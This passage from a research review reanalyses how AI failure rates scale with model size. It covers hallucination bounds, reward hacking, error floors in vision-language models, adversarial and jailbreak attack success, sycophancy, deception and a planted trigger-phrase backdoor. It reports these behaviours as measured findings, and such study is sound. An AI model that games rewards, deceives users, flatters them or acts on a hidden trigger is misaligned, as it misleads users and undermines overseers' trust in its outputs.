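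More scale might eventually remove the failures that shrink slowly, but a developer would do better to find them and treat them separately. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the official registries, which would help a model of any size.

### When the input does not determine the answer

Some failures would remain even with unlimited data and computation. If 80% of patients with identical medical records recover, the best prediction for each of them is recovery, and it is wrong 20% of the time. In general, the best possible classifier chooses the most probable answer y for each input x. Its error rate is

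1 − (average over inputs of the highest P(y|x))

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any model can reach with a given input. A larger model cannot reduce it, but a more informative input can. Suppose 80% of patients recover, and a model has no information about which ones. Its best option is to predict recovery for everyone, which is wrong for 20% of patients. Now suppose the model also sees the result of a blood test. A quarter of patients test positive, and only 20% of them recover. Everyone who tests negative recovers. Predicting recovery only for patients who test negative would be wrong for 5% of all patients.

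Majumdar applies this idea to generated text. The reliability ceiling R* is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves, or I(X;Y)/H(Y). Here H(Y) is the entropy of the output, and I(X;Y) is how much knowing the input reduces that entropy. Some of the remaining uncertainty is resolvable, meaning that it depends on information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a document the user did not attach. The rest is subjective and depends on matters with no fixed answer, such as taste.

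A task's output might have 10 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The prompt resolves 7 bits, the missing document would resolve 2 more, and the last bit is a matter of taste. R* is then 70%, and supplying the document would raise it to 90%. The loss has a resolvable floor of 2 bits and a subjective floor of 1 bit. According to Majumdar, scaling lowers neither floor, extra context can remove the resolvable one, and nothing removes the subjective one. A developer who needs a loss below the subjective floor has to redefine the task, for example by leaving questions of taste to a person.

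These floors on the loss need not be floors on the failure rate, as with the image generators of Henighan and colleagues. A request for a birthday greeting has thousands of good answers. No model can predict which one someone wrote, so the loss has a high floor, yet every response could be acceptable. Majumdar makes a similar point about code, where many different programs pass the same tests. The paper does derive a lower bound on the failure rate, but the bound weakens as more answers count as correct and becomes trivial when the output has little uncertainty. But a test that accepts only one reference answer would count most good greetings as failures, creating a measurement floor.

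Majumdar is less convincing on factual questions. The paper classes missing world knowledge as missing context, which scaling cannot supply. But a question about the capital of France has one fixed answer, so the answer's entropy given the question is zero. A model can learn such facts in training, and a larger model can store more of them.

The evidence for ceilings in practice is also limited. Majumdar compared the best scores on published benchmarks and found that the leading models had nearly the same score, well below the maximum, on most of the writing benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the leaders were that close, the top scores were almost perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but leading models could also stall at similar scores because they learned from similar data or because the test is flawed. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the reliability ceiling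 directly.

### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often base models make false statements, or "hallucinate". Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

In the judging task, half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The model's own probabilities provide the judgments. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

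err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

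The argument starts from the assumption that the training text contains no errors. This favors the model, because real text contains mistakes that the model could copy.

The next premise is that the model misclassifies some statements. It can accept a false statement, which means generating it with a probability above 1/|E|, or reject a valid one, which means giving a low probability to a statement that appears in the training text.

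Calibration connects the statements a model rejects to its errors. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects the same total probability as they have in the training text. If it rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the text, it must give 30% of its probability to rejected statements, whether valid or invalid.

The final premise is that false statements far outnumber valid ones. Each rejected valid statement receives a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these statements receive at most |V|/|E|. Almost all of the 30% therefore goes to false statements. The bound follows from adding the two kinds of misjudgment and allowing for imperfect calibration.

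If a model has had no chance to learn a person's birthday, and the training text always states a date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the items. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a random guess would also be wrong 99.7% of the time.

To estimate how many facts are like this, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the statements in a sample concern facts that appear only once, then about 20% of new statements will concern facts missing from the sample. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is therefore at least about 20%. With a billion training statements, the correction terms lower this bound only to about 19%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not cover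 prompts or abstaining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it sets the same floor for base models of any size, provided the training text stays the same. Adding text lowers the floor only if it repeats rare facts often enough to outweigh the new rare facts it introduces.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Suppose 90% of the training text about birthdays gives a date and 10% says the date is unknown. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement. It rejects all the valid dates, so 2·err_iiv is 0.9. It also gives a probability of 1 to an answer that makes up only 10% of the text, so δ is 0.9 as well, and the bound falls below zero.

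Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can have other goals. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

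The same reasoning applies to some questions that contain enough information to determine their answers. No feasible computation can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a calibrated model would make errors on such requests unless it abstained.

Whether the bound implies a floor for a finished product depends on what the test counts as a failure. If only false statements count, a model can reach a failure rate of zero by declining to answer. If "I don't know" also counts, the questions that the model cannot answer remain failures.

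### Training that rewards the failure

Models often guess when they could abstain, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who optimize for such scores reward guessing in models of every size.

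The effect on a failure curve depends on what the researcher plots. If k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and g is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, then

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − k)·g

A larger model usually knows more, which raises k and lowers the share of wrong answers. But if the scoring rewards guessing, g can stay close to 100% however large the model becomes, and a plot of g would then show a plateau.

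Changing the scoring removes the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, from guessing, so it does better to abstain. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score is zero, the same as for abstaining. For any confidence threshold t, the corresponding penalty is t/(1 − t).

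Other failures have similar causes. In a review of earlier work, Canale cites research that linked sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, to training on human preferences. Canale also cites research that reduced sycophancy with little effort by using synthetic examples. Scale can make such failures worse, because more capable models are often better at exploiting a faulty reward.

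Sometimes a failure curve flattens because the failure rate depends mainly on a resource other than the one on the horizontal axis. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. In one experiment that Canale cites, the harm from optimizing too hard for those scores depended strongly on the size of the reward model and only weakly on the size of the language model. The experiment covered only two sizes of language model, but it suggests how a researcher who enlarged only the language model could find a plateau that a larger reward model would lower.

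In recent results on factual questions, g varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, calls g the "hallucination rate" in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and counts partly correct answers among the remaining questions. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly than Astra.

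A model that knows more can still make more false statements. On the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

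The developers do not disclose enough about these models to separate the effects of size and training, but a comparison between two OpenAI models suggests that knowledge is not the main factor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A model with a low rate is less useful if it also declines questions that it would have answered correctly, and the rate alone does not measure how often that happens.

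A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions. Lowering the hallucination rate to 4% would cut that share to 1.6%. The model would have to answer 97% of questions correctly to get the same result from greater knowledge alone.

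## Published trends in robustness, error and misbehavior, examined again

### Reward hacking: two curves through four rates

Yao and colleagues reported reward-hacking rates of 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3% for their four models, which had 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but they fitted no curve to these rates. We can fit both curves to see what the rates imply about larger models.

All four models answered the same 320 test questions, 239 harmless and 81 risky. The last two rates therefore amount to about 61 and 59 hacked answers. Each rate has a sampling error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the counts are also compatible with a true drop of six points between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

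A power law without a floor, fitted to the logarithms of the rates, gives 16% at 32 billion parameters and 8% at 320 billion. If we instead weight each rate by its sampling error, the same kind of curve gives 14.5% and 6.1%. The table uses the weighted method and shows the best curve for each possible floor.

| Floor held at | Best exponent b | Misfit | Predicted rate at 320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
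| 0% | 0.38 | 9.6 | 6.1% |
| 5% | 0.48 | 8.1 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.66 | 6.2 | 11.1% |
| 15% | 0.98 | 4.7 | 15.2% |
| 18% | 1.25 | 5.5 | 18.0% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 7.5 | 20.0% |

If sampling error were the only noise, the 95% interval for the floor would run from about 4% to 21% and exclude zero. But the best curve would then fit too badly, with a misfit of 4.7. With four rates and three parameters, the misfit should average 1, and chance would produce 4.7 or more only about 3% of the time. Either the equation is wrong or something besides sampling error moved the rates, such as differences between training runs. If we enlarge the noise until the best curve's misfit is 1, setting the floor to zero raises the misfit by only 1.0. That is below the cutoff of 3.84, so the interval then includes zero. AICc is not usable with only four models.

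Leaving out one model at a time shows how much the fitted floor depends on each model. When three failure rates are left, the floor curve usually passes through all of them exactly.

| Model left out | Fitted floor | Rate predicted for that model | Rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 18.3% | 295% | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 18.3% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 9.8% | 26.5% | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 0% | 9.6% | 18.3% |

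The fitted floor can be anything from zero to the largest model's rate, and none of the curves comes close to predicting the missing rate.

The model with 8 billion parameters matters most. Without it, a power law with no floor fits the other three rates to within one percentage point. That curve predicts 27.6% for the omitted model, 8.5 points more than the 19.1% Yao and colleagues measured. The case for a floor therefore depends on whether 19.1% is typical of models of that size or whether this training run happened to go well.

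Yao and colleagues also trained the same four sizes with two other rewards. A reward that compared answers with a reference gave rates of 25.5%, 16.6%, 14.5% and 11.9%. One that also checked whether the answer mentioned things visible in the picture gave 27.7%, 20.0%, 17.2% and 14.1%. A power law without a floor fits both series about as well as sampling error allows, with misfits of 3.2 and 1.8 where we would expect 2. Neither series has a comparable dip at 8 billion parameters. This makes an unusual training run more plausible, though it doesn't rule out a floor under the original reward, since a floor can depend on the reward.

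The smallest model was also compressed to 4-bit precision during the first stage of training, while the others were left uncompressed. This could have raised its hacking rate and made the curve look steeper at the start.

The judge's false positives could account for part of an 18% floor, but probably not all of it. It flagged only 11.9% of the largest model's answers under the second reward, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that, unless it makes more mistakes on answers from models trained with the original reward.

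In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the question, and compared three training algorithms at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, hacking stayed at 67% to 68% at every size. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Testing only RLOO would have produced a nearly flat curve, but at the two larger sizes DAPO's rate was about 20 points lower with the same reward.

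### Twenty floors for models that read images

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* does fit floors, and it reports enough detail to check them. It covers 26 vision-language models in five series, with six sizes in each of three InternVL series and four in each of two Qwen series. The models answered multiple-choice questions about detailed pictures from four benchmarks, at six or seven image sizes. For each combination of series and benchmark, the paper fits

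L = c + A/N^α + B/R^β

where L is the error rate, c is the floor, N is the size of the model's language component and R is the number of visual tokens, the pieces of image information that the model processes.

The fitting program selected each floor from 55 values, the lowest of which was 0.1%. It selected that lowest value in 12 of the 20 fits. No floor was above 1% on two of the benchmarks, HR-Bench and V\* Bench. The high floors came from the other two, and the table gives them with 95% intervals that the paper obtained by resampling the images.

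| Series | Sizes | Floor on MME-RealWorld | Floor on TreeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 6 | 0.1% (0.1–2%) | 0.1% (0.1–14%) |
| InternVL3 | 6 | 36% (0.1–44%) | 6% (0.1–52%) |
| InternVL3.5 | 6 | 46% (44–48%) | 50% (0.1–56%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4 | 0.1% (0.1–6%) | 24% (0.1–54%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 8% (0.1–34%) | 40% (0.1–52%) |

If these floors measured a limit set by the questions, they should agree across the five series. On MME-RealWorld, the interval for the floor is 0.1% to 2% for InternVL2.5 and 44% to 48% for InternVL3.5, so at most one can contain such a limit. On TreeBench, four of the five intervals run from the lowest allowed value to more than 50%, so the data hardly constrain the floor.

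Of the 20 fits, only the one for InternVL3.5 on MME-RealWorld has an interval that excludes the lowest allowed floor. That interval depends on the maximum exponent the fitting program allows. Lowering the maximum from 10, the value in the main analysis, to 3 reduced the fitted floor from 46% to 38%, well outside the original 95% interval. Resampling images captures the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions, but not from having only six models or from the form of the equation.

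One problem is that image size barely changed the number of visual tokens for InternVL models. Within a typical group, the highest number was only 1.22 times the lowest. In nine of the twelve InternVL fits, the data could not determine the exponent β, so it rose to its maximum of 10 and the other parameters shifted to compensate.

The TreeBench fits for InternVL2.5 and InternVL3.5 show how little a fitted floor can mean. One floor is 0.1% and the other is 50%. The next table gives the error rates on the two curves with unlimited visual tokens, so that only model size affects them.

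| Size of language component | InternVL2.5 (floor 0.1%) | InternVL3.5 (floor 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 64% | 61% |
| 6.6 billion | 58% | 55% |
| 33 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 3.3 trillion | 41% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 50% |

Over the sizes the researchers tested, the two curves never differ by more than about three points. The first has an exponent of 0.057, so halving the error above its floor would take a model nearly 200,000 times larger. Although one curve has a floor and the other has practically none, both imply that no developer could bring the failure rate down to an acceptable level by scaling.

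The paper also splits the benchmarks into perception and reasoning questions, fits 40 separate floors, and concludes that the floors are higher for reasoning. The average floor is 15.5% for reasoning and 7.3% for perception. But the median for both is 0.1%, the lowest value allowed, so the difference in averages comes entirely from a minority of fits. Floors of 20% or more appear in 5 of 15 reasoning fits and 5 of 25 perception fits. The gap between those two proportions would be smaller than its standard error even if the fits were independent.

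Another analysis in the paper groups the questions by scene type and required skill. The highest of the 33 resulting error floors is 78%, for reasoning about aerial and satellite pictures. In that fit, model size has no effect on error, and the exponent for visual tokens is at the lowest value allowed. The models clearly did badly on these questions, but we can't use a curve in which size has no effect to predict how well they would do if scaled up.

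### What individual questions add

The same study also followed each question separately, and these results are more informative than the fitted floors. It defines a trajectory as one model series' answers to one question across every model and image size. Of 19,890 trajectories, 20.0% had an average accuracy above 90%, 49.4% averaged between 20% and 90%, and 30.7% averaged below 20%.

On HR-Bench, all five fitted floors were 0.1%, yet 23.0% of the trajectories in a matched sample stayed below 20% accuracy. A floor near zero implies that models would eventually answer almost all of those questions correctly. The aggregate curve can approach zero because errors on other questions are falling, and the equation assumes that the total will keep falling in the same way. As with mixtures of failures that shrink at different speeds, the average doesn't show the failures that determine the error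 rate at large scale.

Averaging over all image sizes could make a question look harder than it is, because the smallest images leave out detail. The researchers therefore looked at the quarter of configurations with the most computation. Of the 5,392 persistently low trajectories, 85.3% were still below 20% accuracy in that quarter, and 6.6% reached 50%. These trajectories made up 34.1% of the sample and had an average accuracy of 8.6%, so they contributed about 31 percentage points to the error rate.

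Selecting trajectories for low accuracy also picks up some that were merely unlucky. To check this, the researchers classified the trajectories using half of the configurations and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy in the low group was again only 7% to 9%, so luck explains little of the low accuracy.

Many of the same questions were difficult for every series. Of the questions that all five series answered, 17.95% stayed below 20% accuracy in all five. If each series had independently failed on a random 30.7% of questions, about 0.3% would have stayed below 20% in all five. Something about these questions must make them hard, or the series must share a weakness, perhaps from similar training data.

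This is better evidence of persistent failure than any of the 20 fitted floors, and it needs no assumption about the shape of a curve. But it covers only the models tested. The largest Delphi model suddenly solved a quarter of the mathematics problems on which smaller ones had almost always failed, and the same could happen here. Also, although accuracy stayed flat, the probability that a model gave to the correct option did change in many cases. Between the lowest and highest quarters of computation, it rose by more than 5 points in 32.1% of the low trajectories and fell by more than 5 points in 27.8%.

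A stricter definition also requires that this probability hardly change with scale. It leaves 9.5% of trajectories, or 8.2% after adjusting for guessing. The share ranged from 3.5% to 18.4% when the researchers varied the thresholds, so the size of the persistent group depends heavily on how one defines it.

Another advantage of individual questions over an aggregate floor is that someone could read the ones every series gets wrong and find out which have faulty answer keys, which lack necessary information and which are simply hard. These causes call for different remedies, and a fitted floor of 30% would not show which applies.

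One experiment in the study does isolate the effect of missing information. The researchers gave one 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model more and more visual tokens on V\* Bench. With the original pictures, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 83.8%. When they first shrank the pictures to 224 pixels and enlarged them again, the same increase raised accuracy only from 46.1% to 52.9%, because shrinking had destroyed detail that no number of tokens could restore. A study that used only the degraded pictures would have found a plateau, even though the same model improves much more with the original pictures.

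### A line that reaches zero

A researcher can also rule out a floor by accident, through the choice of curve. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters on six kinds of altered pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the alteration. Averaged over the six kinds, it followed

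attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by 13.4 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative beyond that, so it can't be right for much larger models. It also has no parameter that could represent a floor. A good fit would therefore not be evidence that robustness has no limit.

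Other curves can match the line at both ends of the tested range. The table compares the line with a power law and with a curve that has a floor of 8%, slightly below the study's lowest rate of 10.3%.

| Parameters | Straight line | Power law, no floor | Floor of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 240 million | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| 2.9 billion | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 35 billion | 0% | 8% | 11% |

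The three curves differ by up to six points in the middle of the range. Data from 36 similar models might be enough to tell the line from the other two, but these models differed in architecture, training method and data. One classifier with 198 million parameters had a rate of 16.8%, about 13 points below the line. With that much scatter, a two-point difference between the power law and the curve with a floor would be very hard to detect.

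Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in one equation, the effect of model size barely changed, at 12.5 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of data fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. For models trained on 142 million images, the new equation reaches zero at about 49 billion parameters, so it has the same defect.

They had no unaltered originals for some of the altered pictures, so they had to estimate attack success indirectly. On cases where they knew the answer, this method gave rates about 3 percentage points too low on average. That error matters little at a rate of 40%, but it could hide much of a low floor.

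Zimmerli and colleagues also compared models with six people on one kind of alteration. The people were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty. At the hardest level, even the best models misidentified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify. Most of these failures were therefore real mistakes, whereas invalid pictures account for much of the floor that Bartoldson and colleagues reported.

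### From a failure rate to the cost of reaching it

Findings on the robustness of language models had been less orderly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early study. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, it found that larger language models were not consistently more robust, and that for a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders. But larger models gained more from defensive training, so the advantage might eventually shift to defenders.

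Canale reanalyzed the public data from that study without estimating a floor for the failure rate. Canale set a target rate of 10% and calculated how much computation each model needed to reach it. This method resembles the benchmark dose in toxicology because the target lies within the measured range. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes.

The data cover Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which Howe and colleagues turned into classifiers and trained to resist attacks. The main task was recognizing spam, with two training runs at each size. All 16 runs reduced attack success to 10% or less and kept it there at the next measurement, while accuracy on ordinary messages stayed within 2 points of its starting value. On this task and with this training, attack success therefore has no floor above 10%, even for very small models.

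The computation needed to reach the target grew roughly as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The computation for the original training grew in proportion to N, so the defense took a smaller share of it in larger models, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest.

This exponent is far better determined than most floors. It stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one model size was left out. When Canale left out the largest models, a fit to the rest predicted the largest models' costs to within the stated uncertainty. Targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47. Three other tasks gave exponents from 0.35 to 0.49, although one of these was too uncertain to show that the relative cost was falling.

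The weak point is that the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest models went through 60 rounds of defensive training and the largest through 5. Canale notes that this probably raised the cost for small models and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but fitting them alone gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the difference in rounds lowered the exponent. Costs may also rise faster at larger sizes, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

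With a weaker form of defensive training, no model of any size reached the 10% target. The lowest attack success rates in those experiments were between 15% and 35%. A better training method brings the rate below 15% even for the smallest models, but a researcher who had only the weaker method's results might have concluded that scale cannot bring it that low.

### Misbehavior does not follow one trend

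Canale's pilot study of Qwen2.5 models, which gave the exponent of 0.48 for undesirable stated dispositions, also covered three other kinds of failure, using the same corrective training at every model size. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (exponent −0.05). For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, too close to 1 for Canale to tell whether correction takes relatively less computation in larger models.

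The fourth failure was a hidden behavior, triggered by a particular phrase, that Canale had planted in models of five sizes. When the training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior, but without the phrase it survived at four of the five sizes. A plot of the failure rate against model size would look flat in the second case, but only because the training never addressed the problem.

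Most published trends in misbehavior rest on much less evidence. Canale's survey found that most comparisons use two to five model sizes within one family. In one study Canale cites, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. If that decline followed a power law without a floor, its exponent would be about 0.15, and halving the 14% rate would take a model about 110 times larger. But a curve with a floor anywhere up to about 14% would fit those two rates equally well.

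Failure rates can also move in opposite directions as models in one family get larger. Another study in the survey compared Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Reliance on language shortcuts instead of the picture fell from 27.5% in the smaller model to 4.7% in the larger one, but visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

### Attack success by model size

Pal provides recent attack success rates for language models of very different sizes. Each model received 400 harmful requests in a plain test, then the same requests in a harder test.

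| Model | Parameters | Plain test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |

Three models per family are too few for any fit to identify a floor, but the rates do show whether the decline is slowing. On the harder test, the decline speeds up: its steepness on logarithmic axes rises from 0.12 between the first two models to 0.60 between the last two in the Qwen2.5 family, and from 0.18 to 0.36 in the Llama family. A curve with a floor can only become less steep, so the best fit to either series has a floor of zero. On the plain test, the Llama rates lie almost exactly on a power law, with a steepness of 0.37 and then 0.36.

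This is weak evidence against a floor, because other things changed along with size. Pal ran compressed versions of the small models on one machine and used the large ones through online services, which may add their own filters. The large Llama model is also from a different generation than the small ones.

Measurement error could also have changed the shape of the trend. The smallest models gave many confused replies that were neither refusals nor answers. In a deliberately harsh check, Pal subtracted all such replies from the success rates. The Qwen2.5 rates became 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, with almost no difference between the two smaller models.

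On the harder test, Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 12.6%, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, had 12.0%. These similar rates are weak evidence of a plateau, because the models come from different developers, and rates can differ by almost 30 points between developers even when the models are similar in size. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a rate of 25.4%, less than half that of the similarly sized Llama model. Mixtral had a higher rate than Phi-3.5-mini, 41.0%, despite having 47 billion parameters.

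Pal's steep trend also conflicts with an earlier benchmark, HarmBench, which found no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal suggests that the difference may come from including much smaller models and from the type of attack, in which case the shape of the curve depends on the test as much as on the models.

### The studies compared

The table adds two studies from earlier sections, the image classifiers of Bartoldson and colleagues and the safety probes of Wu and Wei.

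| Study | Models | Range (parameters) | Curve | Floor claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 4 | 2–32 billion | None | Hacking persists; no level given | Any floor from 0 to about 20% is possible; the bend depends on one model |
| *Not All Error Yields to Scale* | 26, in series of 4 or 6 | 1–72 billion | Floor curve in model size and visual tokens | 0.1% to 50%, depending on series and benchmark | Floors mostly unidentified; good evidence that some questions stay hard over the tested range |
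| Zimmerli and colleagues | 36 | 20 million–2.9 billion | Straight line in the logarithm of size | None; the line reaches zero | The curve cannot represent a floor, so the fit is no evidence against one |
| Canale, using data from Howe and colleagues | 8 sizes, 16 runs | 7.6 million–2.6 billion | Power law for the cost of reaching a 10% rate | None | No floor above 10% on the spam task with the stronger training |
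| Pal | 3 in each of two families | 0.5–72 billion | Straight lines in the logarithm of size | None | No sign of flattening within families, but training and serving also changed |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8 sizes, 238 runs | 6–316 million | Floor curve in size, data and picture quality | 10% | Some limit on this test is likely; its level is uncertain |
| Wu and Wei | 20 | 0.5–72 billion in the main family | Power law without a floor | None | Errors keep falling over the tested range; a floor of 3% on false statements remains possible |
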